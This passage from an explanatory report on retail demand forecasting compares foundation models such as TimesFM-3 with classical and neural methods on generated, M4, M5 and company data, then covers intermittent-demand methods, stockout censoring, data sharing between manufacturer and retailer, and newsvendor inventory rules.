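TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 cases, AutoARIMA in 10 and seasonal naive in 4. This comparison is slightly unfair to TimesFM-3 because it uses whichever classical method turned out best in each case. Tests against one fixed method at a time avoid this problem. TimesFM-3 won 113 of these 180 tests and lost 19, but against AutoARIMA it won only 11 and lost 9. The experiment usually couldn't detect differences below about 6%, so the near tie with AutoARIMA doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate.

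### The worst case for each method

Dividing each method's error by the lowest error in the same case shows how far behind each method can fall:

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two-cycle cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
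| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

Other foundation models were less reliable than TimesFM-3. The worst ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. A company therefore can't assume that a different pretrained model would be as safe.

AutoARIMA's worst result came on seasonal data with only 24 monthly values. A seasonal model has to estimate a 12-month pattern from only two values for each month. The software penalises additional parameters, so AutoARIMA never selected a seasonal model for these series and AutoETS rarely did. On data generated by an exponential smoothing model, AutoETS had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for seasonal naive. The correct model was among its options, but there was too little data to fit it. A second software package produced the same failures.

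With 48 or more values, AutoARIMA found the seasonal pattern. Its error on the seasonal ARIMA data was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's, which the table shows as TimesFM-3's error being 27–31% higher. Theta got worse as these series grew longer, its MASE rising from 1.94 at 48 values to 4.16 at 200. The seasonal pattern gradually changes, but Theta's seasonal adjustment estimates one fixed pattern from the whole history.

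The worst ratios also depend on seasonal naive having the correct season length. In a follow-up experiment, the classical methods used a season only if a test detected one, and the test required at least three cycles. On series with two cycles, seasonal naive therefore ignored the season and also failed. AutoARIMA's error on the short seasonal ARIMA series was still 2.30, but its worst ratio fell to 1.58, close to TimesFM-3's 1.55, because the best alternative had become much worse. For a shop with two years of monthly sales, TimesFM-3 is a safe choice, but so is repeating last year's sales if the shop knows that demand is seasonal.

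### Breaks, outliers and longer horizons

In the process with a jump, the level changes by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the history. TimesFM-3 and the best classical method had similar point forecasts. But the classical methods treated the jump as noise, which made their 80% prediction intervals so wide that they contained 97% or more of the later values. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83–89%. A shop that used the classical intervals to set its safety stock after such a jump would hold far too much stock.

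Ebrahim and colleagues then gave every series its own random parameters and added outliers and heavy-tailed noise, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution. Across these versions, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while the lowest worst ratio of any classical method was between 2.09 and 2.32. AutoARIMA kept its lead on seasonal ARIMA data with heavy-tailed noise alone. With outliers, it led at only two of the three longer lengths, by 15% and 5%.

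TimesFM-3 was less reliable over long horizons. Even excluding the S-shaped growth series, its worst ratio for periods 25 to 48 was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for AutoARIMA. On the longest S-shaped series, growth had already levelled off near 200 when the forecast began, but by period 48 TimesFM-3's average forecast had fallen to 128, TimesFM-2.5's to 98 and Chronos-2's to 146. TimesFM-3's MASE was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last value. The cause of the decline can't be determined from this experiment, but a planner should compare any long-range forecast from these models with the current level of sales.

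### The check on M4

Generated series are cleaner than real ones, so the researchers also forecast the official 18-month test period of 1,000 monthly M4 series. They then repeated the test with only the last 24 months of history:

| Method | MASE, full history | MASE, last 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| M4 runner-up | 0.889 | |
| Smyl's M4 winner | 0.907 | |
| TiRex | 0.916 | 1.027 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.917 | 1.087 |
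| TimesFM-3 | 0.929 | 1.046 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.929 | 1.096 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.939 | 1.175 |
| Theta | 1.006 | 1.150 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 |

On M4's own score, TimesFM-3 was level with the entries ranked fifth to seventh in 2018 and behind the top four. With the full history, it tied with the average of three classical methods. With two years of data, its error was about 5% lower than that average's, which is consistent with the failures on short generated series. The sample contains only series with at least ten years of training data, and some of them may have been in the foundation models' pretraining data.

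To rule out memorised test values, the researchers also forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the end of TimesFM-3's documented training data. AutoARIMA's average MASE was 0.540 and TimesFM-3's was 0.607, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On a few series, TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement much too far, which raised its average.

### Croston's method and its successors

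M4 contains no sporadic series, but many shops and warehouses sell products that customers buy only now and then. Suppose the bakery also takes orders for trays of party rolls. An order arrives on three days in ten, for five trays on average, so mean demand is 1.5 trays a day.

Exponential smoothing handles such demand poorly. Its forecast jumps after every order and then declines, so it is highest just after an order and lowest just before the next. J. D. Croston proposed an alternative in 1972 that smooths the size of orders and the time between them separately, as Türkmen, Januschowski and colleagues (2020), in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes*, explain. After each order of size $z$ that arrives $q$ days after the previous one,

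$$\hat z_{\text{new}} = \hat z + \alpha(z-\hat z), \qquad \hat q_{\text{new}} = \hat q + \alpha(q-\hat q), \qquad \text{daily forecast} = \frac{\hat z_{\text{new}}}{\hat q_{\text{new}}}.$$

With an average order of 5 trays, an average interval of 3.33 days and $\alpha = 0.1$, the forecast is 1.5 trays a day. If an order for 7 trays then arrives two days after the previous one, the estimates become 5.2 trays and 3.2 days, and the forecast rises to about 1.63 trays a day. It stays there until the next order.

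Croston's forecasts are slightly too high on average, because dividing by an uncertain interval introduces a bias. For example, if the estimated interval is 2 days half the time and 4 days the other half, its average is 3 days, and 1/3 is 0.33, but the average of 1/2 and 1/4 is 0.375. The Syntetos–Boylan approximation (SBA) corrects this bias by multiplying the forecast by $1-\alpha/2$, which lowers 1.63 to 1.54.

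The TSB method, named after Teunter, Syntetos and Babai, smooths the probability of an order instead of the interval between orders. It updates this probability every day, including days without orders. With a smoothing parameter of 0.1, ten days without an order reduce the estimated probability from 30% to about 10%. Croston's forecast doesn't change during those ten days, so it can stay too high for a product that customers have stopped buying. ADIDA adds up demand over longer periods, so that fewer periods have zero demand, then forecasts the totals and splits the forecast back into the original periods.

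Türkmen and colleagues cite a comparison of such methods on real data that found no strong evidence in favour of any one. They all estimate average demand and give the same forecast for every future day, so none can predict on which day the next order will arrive.

### Why a zero forecast wins on absolute error

The party rolls follow the same process as the sporadic series in *Foundation or Formula?*. There is no order on 70% of days, so median demand is zero and expected absolute error is lowest for a forecast of zero, as in the earlier M5 example. It is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 trays for a forecast of 0, and about 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 2.1 trays for the correct mean of 1.5. Yet a bakery that followed the zero forecast would never make any party rolls. The root mean squared error is lower for the mean, at 2.54 trays compared with 2.95 for a forecast of 0.

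TimesFM-3 uses the median as its point forecast, as do many other foundation models. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, point out that such a forecast is zero whether the chance of demand is 1% or 49%. These are the study's results on sporadic demand, as ranges over the four history lengths:

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias | Periods in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.79 to 0.83 | −0.72 to −0.67 | −91 to −81 |
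| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68 to 0.78 | 0.77 to 0.81 | −0.67 to −0.57 | −81 to −74 |
| TimesFM-3, average of nine quantiles | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.76 | −0.06 to −0.01 | −10 to −4 |
| Average of past demand | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.69 to 0.74 | −0.07 to −0.02 | −13 to −3 |
| SBA | 0.92 to 1.03 | 0.69 to 0.76 | −0.04 to 0.05 | −7 to 2 |
| TSB | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.72 to 0.76 | −0.10 to 0.00 | −17 to −1 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 0.77 | −0.05 to −0.03 | −12 to −3 |

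Bias is the average of forecast minus demand, on the same scale as MASE. The last column is the sum of the surplus or shortage at the end of each period, if the shop stocks exactly the forecast amount each time and carries any difference forward. With a forecast of zero and steady demand, the shortage grows from one period's demand after the first period to twelve after the last, for a total of 78. A score of around −80 therefore means that the shop supplies almost nothing.

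The zero forecast had the best MASE at every length. TimesFM-3's 22–26% lead over the general-purpose classical methods therefore came from forecasting close to zero. The other foundation models behaved similarly.

TimesFM-3's full predicted distribution was much more useful than its median. Averaging its nine quantiles gave an almost unbiased forecast, with about the same RMSSE as SBA. Averaging would not help if the chance of demand were below 10%, because an accurate model's quantiles, up to the 90th percentile, would all be zero, and so would their average.

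TimesFM-3's quantile forecasts had a pinball loss of 0.288 to 0.325. Using the quantiles of past demand as the forecast was slightly better, at 0.282 to 0.314. AutoARIMA was worse, at 0.341 to 0.380, because its normal distribution gives some probability to negative demand. The generated orders arrive independently of one another, so TimesFM-3 had no pattern to find beyond their frequency and size, though real demand might contain other patterns.

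### Neural networks on real sporadic demand

Türkmen and colleagues tested recurrent networks on five real datasets: car parts, a collection called Auto, aircraft parts from Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), products from an online shop, and M5. The networks replace the smoothing in Croston's method, so they can learn patterns such as alternating short and long gaps between orders. They also predict a full distribution. Their distributions were better than those of the Croston-type models on every dataset except Auto, which had only 18 months of training data.

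The point forecasts improved less consistently. On car parts, the best network had an RMSE of 1.06, compared with 1.36 for TSB and 1.51 for a forecast of zero. On the RAF data, where about 90% of months have no demand, no method did much better than forecasting zero. The RMSE was 16.61 for the best network, 16.55 for Croston's method and 16.79 for the zero forecast.

The researchers left out MASE because a zero forecast often had the best score. But the zero forecast also had the best RMSSE on the RAF data, at 1.42 compared with 1.71 for TSB, probably because RMSSE takes the square root for each product before averaging. For example, suppose a part has a 10% chance each month that a customer needs one unit. In 53% of six-month tests, the part has no demand and a zero forecast scores a perfect 0. Averaged over many of these parts, the unscaled error is 0.21 for the zero forecast and 0.25 for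 the correct mean of 0.1. Switching from absolute to squared errors is therefore not enough to prevent a zero forecast from scoring best on very slow-moving products with short test periods. Averaging the squared errors across products before taking the root would avoid the problem.

Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, compared larger networks with simple ones on the same five collections, with more than 40,000 series in total. They judged mainly the quantile forecasts, and trained every network ten times. TiDE, a fairly simple network without attention, was the most accurate overall, with DLinear close behind. This table shows how much higher or lower the other networks' average scaled loss was than TiDE's when all of them predicted a negative binomial distribution:

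| | M5 | Online shop | Auto | Car parts | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | −0.01 | +0.30 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| DeepAR | 0.00 | +0.37 | −0.11 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| PatchTST | −0.02 | +0.32 | +0.28 | +0.07 | +0.09 |

DLinear beat PatchTST, a transformer, on every dataset except M5, where the difference was tiny. Autoformer, the other transformer in the study, was the slowest network and gave unstable results. So a linear model can match transformers on short, sporadic series, as it can on long electricity and traffic series. But the researchers did very little tuning of the networks, which probably hurt the larger ones more. They also dropped LightGBM because it was slow and inaccurate, but the version they used couldn't rescale products with different sales volumes, so this result is weak evidence of how well tree-based models could do.

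The simple networks usually beat models fitted to each product separately, but how much any model helped depended on the data. On M5, using the quantiles of past sales gave a scaled loss of 1.54 at the 90% level. TweedieGP, the best model fitted to individual products there, reduced this to 1.25. On the RAF data, TweedieGP did worse than past quantiles, with a loss of 1.15 against 1.10. When demand is very sparse, a network or statistical model may forecast no better than a simple count of past orders, as in the generated series.

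Schoess and von Wangenheim tested only the timing of demand. They measured how well 12 foundation models, including TimesFM-3, ranked the next 64 periods by their chance of a sale. A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On sparse M5 products, a simple reference such as the weekly pattern of past sales scored 0.043. The best foundation model added 0.013, and a small classifier trained to predict sales from a foundation model's internal features added 0.033. Even the best of these scores is close to random, so past sales are of very little use for predicting which day a slow-moving product will next sell. The models received no data on prices or promotions, which might improve the predictions.

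### When the less accurate forecast fills more orders

A spare-parts warehouse that Chin and colleagues studied is judged on complete orders, so an order fails if even one part is missing. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, compared 38 forecasting methods on 3,828 of its parts. They then used each method's forecasts to set stock levels by the same rule and replayed 20,330 real orders:

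| Method | Accuracy rank | Orders filled completely | Stock, relative to the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 3 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 8 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 11 | 63% | 1.00 |
| TSB | 15 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Croston | 35 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 37 | 91% | 1.49 |

The accuracy ranking uses a variant of MASE, so it favors low forecasts. Across all 38 methods, the more accurate ones tended to fill fewer orders (rank correlation −0.56). In a sample of 500 parts, TimesFM's forecasts for a year were on average 8.3 units too low and Croston's were 8.9 units too high. Croston's method was nearly unbiased on the generated series, where the frequency of orders never changed. One possible reason for the difference is that its forecast doesn't fall when customers stop ordering a part.

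Croston gave better service partly because it held almost four times as much stock as TimesFM. When Chin and colleagues chose the most economical safety stock for each method separately, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. On a sample of M5 products, which had few months without sales, the relationship reversed, and more accurate methods gave better service. Choosing a method by absolute error can therefore be risky when demand is sparse, but this is no reason to prefer inaccurate forecasts in general.

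Chin and colleagues also reduced the bias in Chronos-2 without retraining it. The model normally rescales each series using its overall mean, which is close to zero when most months have no demand. They used the mean of the months with demand instead. Chronos-2's MASE rose from 0.83 to 0.95, so by that measure the forecasts got worse. But the forecasts went from 2.5 units too low on average to 0.1 too low, and the share of orders filled completely rose from 54% to 63%.

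## Forecasting for physical shops and for online shops

Published results from physical and online shops seem to conflict. On daily sales from 446 shops in Southeast Europe, gradient-boosted trees had much lower errors than neural networks. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both forecast demand with neural networks and report good results. These studies differ in too many ways to prove that trees suit physical shops and networks suit online ones. A 2026 study of a snack manufacturer suggests that access to better data may matter more than the choice between models.

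### Hygiene products in 446 shops

*Comparative analysis of modern machine learning models for retail sales forecasting* (Hobor, Brčić and colleagues, 2026) uses 46,841 daily sales series from a large retailer. The series cover 727 days on average, including 492 days without sales. The inputs include prices, promotions, pension days and the prices of competitors within a kilometre.

The study compared XGBoost and LightGBM with N-BEATS, its successor NHITS and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT). TFT combines a recurrent network with attention and accepts planned prices and promotions as inputs, while the original versions of N-BEATS and NHITS forecast from past values alone.

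The researchers discarded products that were unavailable or out of stock, so that the models would not treat a lack of stock as a lack of demand. About a fifth of the data was still missing. In one version of the training data, they filled gaps in the covariates with simple rules. In the other, they used a neural network called SAITS to estimate the missing values, including missing sales. Its estimates varied far too little. In one product group, its sales estimates had a standard deviation of 0.53, compared with 5.42 for actual sales, and never exceeded 23, although actual sales reached 353.

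The researchers also trained each method in two ways, with a separate model for each of 27 product groups or one joint model for all of them. Even the separate models pool data, since a group has about 1,700 series on average. These are the root mean squared errors for weekly totals:

| Model | Separate | Joint | Separate, with SAITS | Joint, with SAITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.83 | 5.05 | 6.03 | 6.11 |
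| LightGBM | 4.85 | 4.95 | 10.76 | 7.93 |
| TFT | 7.77 | 14.06 | 15.58 | 7.13 |
| NHITS | 12.76 | 13.74 | 16.35 | 7.79 |
| N-BEATS | 13.63 | 13.74 | 15.36 | 7.85 |

The best network result, 7.13, is 48% higher than XGBoost's best. Joint training made the trees slightly less accurate. SAITS nearly halved the errors of the jointly trained networks but made the trees less accurate, LightGBM most of all. N-BEATS and NHITS have identical results on all eight of the study's measures when trained jointly without SAITS, probably because of a copying mistake.

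The size of the trees' lead is hard to trust because the two kinds of model did different tasks. The networks forecast all 182 days of the test period at once, while the trees forecast one day at a time, using actual sales up to the day before. XGBoost's 4.83 is therefore the error of next-day forecasts added up to weeks, and a planner forecasting half a year ahead wouldn't have those recent sales.

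Hobor and colleagues report that the networks did no better when they also received new sales data during the test, and conclude that the difference in procedure didn't matter. But this doesn't show how the trees would have done without recent sales. The result is also odd, because recent sales normally help, and it may mean that the networks were badly fitted. The separate N-BEATS and NHITS models without SAITS overestimated sales by 74% and 85%, and both had higher errors than a forecast of average past sales, whose error was 12.02.

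The classical methods did even worse, with errors of 26.03 for ETS and 27.13 for Theta. Their mean absolute errors were only 28% and 37% higher than that of the simple average, so a few extreme forecasts probably explain much of the poor result. Either way, the study provides little evidence about how exponential smoothing would compare with trees in these shops if it were fitted well.

The difference in computing time is clearer. On one workstation, XGBoost trained in 15 minutes and LightGBM in 36. N-BEATS and NHITS each needed almost two and a half hours for a single pass through the data, and TFT needed more than three days. A chain that wants to retrain every week could not have used TFT on that machine.

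### Zalando's transformer

Zalando had about 1.6 million articles on its platform in 2021. It orders much of its stock well before the season and can't reorder it, so it uses its forecasts mainly to set discounts. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (Kunz, Birr and colleagues, 2023) describes the transformer the company has used for this since 2019. This single global model forecasts weekly demand for every article up to 26 weeks ahead.

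Because price matters so much here, the network has a special output layer for it. For each article and week, the layer gives demand at full price and the extra demand from each further 10 percentage points of discount, up to 70%. The extra demand can't be negative. Without this restriction, the network might forecast lower demand at bigger discounts, because retailers tend to discount articles that are selling badly. Suppose a jacket would sell 40 units at full price, and the first three steps add 5, 8 and 12. The forecast is then 53 units at a 20% discount and 59 at 25%, which is halfway through the third step. The network makes forecasts for 15 discount levels, and another program uses them to choose the most profitable prices.

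Kunz and colleagues compared the model with three others on clothing sales in Germany, using next-week forecasts for ten weeks in 2022. Their "demand error" is the square root of total squared error divided by total squared demand, with more weight on expensive articles:

| Model | Demand error | Bias | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's demand repeated | 0.603 | +8% | 11.75 |
| DeepAR | 0.593 | +9% | 12.44 |
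| LightGBM | 0.489 | +30% | 9.74 |
| Zalando's transformer | 0.449 | −5% | 9.59 |

The transformer's demand error was 8% lower than LightGBM's, but its RMSE was only 1.5% lower. LightGBM's forecasts were 30% too high, and a simple rescaling, like the one a leading M5 entrant used, might have reduced its error. DeepAR hardly improved on repeating the previous week's demand, so using a neural network was not enough to get good forecasts. The transformer was most useful when demand changed suddenly. During the 2022 end-of-season sale, its demand error was 0.491, compared with 0.877 for repeating the previous week's demand.

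Training took about 45 hours and cost about $275. Weekly retraining gave the best results. At that price, it would cost about $14,000 a year, which is very little for a company of this size.

### Error falls as the training data grow

Zalando's researchers also tested whether their model follows a scaling law, as large language models do. In a scaling law, error falls by a constant percentage each time the training data grow by a given factor:

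$$\text{error} = a\,n^{-b},$$

where $n$ is here the number of articles in the training data. If $b$ were 0.05, for example, ten times as many articles would reduce the error by 11%.

They trained the model on samples of different sizes and always tested it on the same set of about 760,000 articles. They kept the number of training steps comparable so that the larger samples wouldn't benefit from longer training. The law held well for two of the three starting dates. To beat a forecast that repeated the last week, the model had to be trained on between 0.2% and 6.6% of the assortment, depending on the date.

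This supports the idea that a large retailer can benefit from a large model. But a larger training sample also contains more of the articles in the test, so part of the improvement may come from training on those articles' histories. The researchers also didn't repeat the experiment with LightGBM, which might improve just as much with more data. In that case, scaling wouldn't explain the transformer's lead.

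Hobor and colleagues saw no such benefit from more data in the shops they studied. Their evidence is weak, though, because they only compared separate training with joint training, and the joint models also had to cover more varied products.

### Amazon's neural forecasters

In 2008, Amazon forecast demand with textbook statistical methods, according to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon’s forecasting algorithm*. These methods worked when demand was stable, but not for new or highly seasonal products. The forecasting team added components for seasons, prices and uncertainty until the system became very hard to maintain. The team then trained a random forest on data pooled across product categories.

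The neural networks the team tried in 2014 and 2015 didn't beat the random forest. A later feed-forward network did, after the team trained it to minimise pinball loss over several horizons. It still used the random forest's hand-made inputs, so much of the improvement seems to have come from the training objective. Amazon Science reports a "15-fold improvement in forecast accuracy" but doesn't name the error measure, so this figure can't be compared with other results.

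The next version learned directly from the raw data. *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (2017) tested several designs on weekly demand for about 60,000 Amazon products. The most accurate design was a convolutional network, which slides small filters along a series instead of updating a memory at each time step.

*MQTransformer* (Eisenach, Patel and Madeka, 2020) added attention to this convolutional design. It creates a separate summary of a product's history for each future week, whereas the older network used the same summary for all of them. The forecast for a week with a planned promotion can therefore draw on earlier promotion weeks. The researchers trained the model on three years of data for about two million products and used another year to test forecasts up to 52 weeks ahead.

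Overall, its pinball loss was 2.3% lower than the convolutional network's for the median and 5.5% lower for the 90th percentile. The gains at the 90th percentile were much larger when demand was unusual, reaching 33% at seasonal peaks and 25% during promotions. An average over the whole year can therefore hide most of a model's value to a retailer that makes much of its money in a few busy weeks.

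The forecasts also changed less as the target week approached. If the forecast for Christmas week jumps from 40 to 60 and back without good reason, warehouse managers may place orders they later regret. MQTransformer reduced this excess volatility by 67% in forecasts of the median and by 95% in forecasts of the 90th percentile.

Eisenach and colleagues also tested their model on sales from Favorita, the Ecuadorian grocery chain. The model's median forecasts had a loss of 0.256, compared with 0.269 for the convolutional network, 0.354 for TFT and 0.574 for DeepAR. Some networks therefore do far better than others on sales from physical shops, and TFT's poor result in the hygiene study doesn't apply to all of them. However, neither this test nor the main one on Amazon's products included tree-based or statistical methods.

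In June 2025, Amazon announced a foundation model that forecasts demand for hundreds of millions of products a day. The company reports that the model helped improve regional forecasts for popular items by 20% and long-range national forecasts for sales events by 10%. It didn't publish the error measure or describe the previous model, so outsiders can't assess these gains.

### Central warehouses and single shops

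Hobor and colleagues suggest that neural networks do well online because central warehouses combine demand from many customers, whereas each physical shop gets only a small part of it. Combining demand can make daily sales much less noisy relative to their average. Suppose a shop sells an average of 0.4 tubes of toothpaste a day and customers arrive independently. It would sell none on 67% of days, and the standard deviation of its daily sales would be 158% of the average. If one warehouse served the customers of all 446 shops, it would sell about 178 tubes a day, with a standard deviation of 7.5% of the average. A model that recognises promotions or seasonal changes could therefore improve forecasts much more at the warehouse.

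Online shops can have sparse data too. Most of Zalando's articles don't sell on most days, because its demand is spread over a very large range of products. Combining sales from a few shops doesn't help much either, since doing so for the ten stores in M5 hardly increased the winner's lead on single products.

The models also differ in how much work went into them. Amazon had been developing its forecasting system for more than a decade, and Zalando designed its network around its own pricing problem. Hobor and colleagues used ready-made networks and chose their settings on a 10% sample of the data. The extra work could explain much of the apparent difference between online and physical shops.

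Physical and online shops both know their own planned prices and promotions, but not what competitors will charge. Hobor and colleagues therefore gave their models competitors' past prices but not their future ones, and a real forecasting system would have the same limit.

### Products without a history

Fashion retailers replace much of their range every season, so many products have few or no past sales. A global model can still forecast sales of these products from their brand, category and price.

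An older approach, the Bass model from 1969, describes how a new product spreads. If $M$ people will eventually buy it and $N$ already have, the number of new buyers in the next period is

$$\left(p + q\,\frac{N}{M}\right)(M-N),$$

where $p$ represents people who buy on their own initiative and $q$ those who imitate earlier buyers. With $M = 1{,}000$, $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.4$, 30 people buy in the first week and about 41 in the second. The difficulty is estimating the three numbers before launch. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that such models need careful calibration early on and assume a restrictive form of growth.

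Borrowing from similar products is risky because products that look alike can sell in very different quantities. *RAID* (2026) cites two versions of Amazon's Echo Dot speaker that have nearly identical descriptions but weekly sales that differ by a factor of 112. The paper's method therefore borrows only the shape of the sales curve. It puts the sales histories of similar products on a common scale, averages them, and multiplies the result by a separate estimate of the new product's sales volume. A forecaster can use the same idea without a neural network, but still has to estimate the volume.

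Comparing each of about two million products with all the others takes too much computation, so Amazon's *MQRetNN* (2022) first retrieves a smaller set of products for the network to use.

Hobor and colleagues included only series with data in both the training and validation periods, so their results don't cover products launched after training, for which pooling should help most.

### When sales understate demand

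Sales can't exceed stock, so a model trained on sales will underestimate demand for products that run out. The error can reinforce itself. Suppose demand for a loaf is 20, 30 or 40 a day with equal probability, and the shop stocks 30. It sells 20, 30 and 30, an average of 26.7. If the manager takes this for average demand and stocks 27, average sales fall to 24.7. If the manager keeps repeating the mistake, the order falls towards 20, the lowest level of demand, and the shop records fewer unsold loaves.

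A better model can't correct for stockouts if its training data contain only sales. The retailer also needs to know when the product was out of stock. Zalando estimates total demand from sales of the sizes that are still available. If L and XL normally account for 40% of a shirt's sales and both are sold out, the other sizes represent 60% of demand, so sales of 30 shirts imply a total demand of 30/0.6 = 50. This works only if the usual shares still apply and few customers buy a different size instead. When a customer who wanted an L takes an M, the estimate counts that customer twice.

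Zalando trains its model on these estimates but leaves them out when measuring accuracy, because the score would otherwise partly measure how well the model reproduces the company's own assumptions. It also hides from the network any weeks with no stock.

A bakery that sells out could use the time of day to estimate how many loaves it would have sold with enough stock. If half of a day's loaves usually sell by noon and all 31 are gone by then, demand was probably about 62. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025) provides sales data for fresh products with stock-outs marked, so that researchers can test such estimates.

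Hobor and colleagues dropped the affected products, which avoids wrong training data. But this also removes products that run out because they are popular, and a shop needs better forecasts most for these products.

### A manufacturer with its customer's data

Manufacturers are even further from the final customer, so steady demand can look erratic to them. Suppose shops take 100 cases of crisps a week from a retailer's warehouse, which orders 500 cases from the manufacturer every five weeks. The shops take about 430 cases every month, but the manufacturer receives one order in most months and none in the others.

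Weisz, Herold and colleagues (2026), in *A collaborative analytics framework for artificial intelligence-based demand forecasting in supply chains*, tested how much a retailer's data would help a manufacturer forecast demand. They studied 87 products from an Austrian snack manufacturer, which normally forecasts with ARIMA from its own shipments to the retailer. They trained one version of XGBoost on those shipments and another on the retailer's deliveries from its warehouses to its shops. Both versions also used weather, promotions and the calendar. They tested monthly forecasts for January to March 2025.

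With the retailer's data, total absolute error was 44.7% lower. However, this figure compares each model with its own kind of data, and deliveries to shops are probably easier to predict than shipments to warehouses. The researchers therefore also compared all the forecasts with the orders that the retailer actually placed with the manufacturer:

| Total absolute error, in units | Manufacturer's shipments | Retailer's deliveries to shops |
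|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 128,950 | not tested |
| XGBoost | 148,555 | 117,099 |

By this stricter standard, the retailer's data reduced XGBoost's error by 21.2% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 35.7%). Replacing ARIMA with the more complex XGBoost on the manufacturer's own data increased the error by 15%.

ARIMA was not tested with the retailer's data, so it is unclear whether the manufacturer would need XGBoost as well as the data to get the improvement. The comparison with the current process matters most to the manufacturer, and that gain is uncertain. XGBoost with the retailer's data had an error 9.2% lower than ARIMA without it, but the confidence interval runs from −1.9% to 19.3%.

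Part of the 21.2% may also come from consistent bias. XGBoost's forecasts from shipments were about 23% too high in total, compared with 5% for its forecasts from the retailer's data. Weisz and colleagues acknowledge that a simple adjustment could in principle correct such a bias. That adjustment might have narrowed the gap without any data from the retailer.

The improvement came mainly from products with high sales. Only 56% of products had lower errors with the retailer's data than with the shipment data, and the difference across products was not statistically significant. The improvement could still be valuable, since errors on big sellers cost the most, but a manufacturer is unlikely to get better forecasts for its whole range.

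The study covers one manufacturer, one retailer, one product category and one three-month test. The researchers ran the XGBoost models on a commercial platform whose settings they couldn't disclose, and two of them work for the company that provides it. They also didn't compare the savings with the cost of sharing data. If a retailer is willing to share its data, a manufacturer could run a cheap test by adding the data to its existing forecasting method before paying for a new one.

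## Inventory simulations on the M3 and M5 data

Most of the comparisons so far measured forecast error, but a company pays for surplus stock and missed sales. An inventory simulation estimates these costs by working out the orders each forecast would have led to, replaying actual demand and recording how much stock was left over or missing. Petropoulos, Wang and Disney simulated monthly industrial series from M3 in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods* (2019) and found that more accurate methods mostly gave better inventory results. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos found in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (2025) that the link in M5's retail sales depended on what a lost sale costs compared with holding stock. A related simulation on M5 data showed that a better ordering policy can save more than a better forecast.

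### The newsvendor rule

Suppose a bakery makes one batch of Easter buns and can't bake more once the shop opens. Each unsold bun costs it $h = 1$, and each bun it is short costs $b = 5$ in lost profit and disappointed customers. Choosing a single quantity before knowing demand is called the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers in the morning.

Adding one more bun to a batch of $Q$ saves $b$ if demand $D$ turns out to be above $Q$, and costs $h$ if it doesn't. The bakery should keep adding buns until the expected saving equals the expected cost, which happens when

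$$P(D \le Q^*) = \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

Here the right-hand side is 5/6, so the batch should be large enough to cover demand 83% of the time. If the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, this quantile is 0.967 standard deviations above the mean, or about 119 buns.

With normal demand, the expected cost of the best order is proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the forecast error:

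$$C = (b+h)\,\varphi(z)\,\sigma, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{b}{b+h}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ gives its quantiles. For these two costs, $C$ is about $1.5\,\sigma$. If the bakery orders the mean instead, $z$ is 0 and the cost is about $2.4\,\sigma$:

| Order | Cost with $\sigma = 20$ | Cost with $\sigma = 18$ |
|---|---|---|
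| Mean forecast (100 buns) | 47.87 | 43.09 |
| 83% quantile (119 or 117 buns) | 29.98 | 26.98 |

Reducing the standard deviation from 20 to 18 lowers the cost by 10%, whether the bakery orders the mean or the right quantile. Ordering the right quantile instead of the mean lowers it by 37%. Even with a standard deviation of 31, ordering the right quantile would cost less than ordering the mean with the original forecast.

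The 37% saving depends on the gap between the two costs. If a surplus bun and a missing bun cost the same, the rule gives the median, which equals the mean when demand is normally distributed, so the rule saves nothing over ordering the mean. A bakery that already orders the right quantile has already made this saving, so any further reduction has to come from better forecasts.

For a one-off order like this, the cost equals six times the pinball loss at the 5/6 quantile. MASE and RMSSE give the same error to a forecast that is ten too low and one that is ten too high, so neither can measure this cost.

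### Lead time and safety stock

Most products keep for longer than a day, and shops reorder them regularly. Many companies use an order-up-to policy, which tops up stock to a target level at each review:

$$\text{order} = \hat D_L + z\,\sigma_L - (\text{stock on hand} + \text{stock on order}).$$

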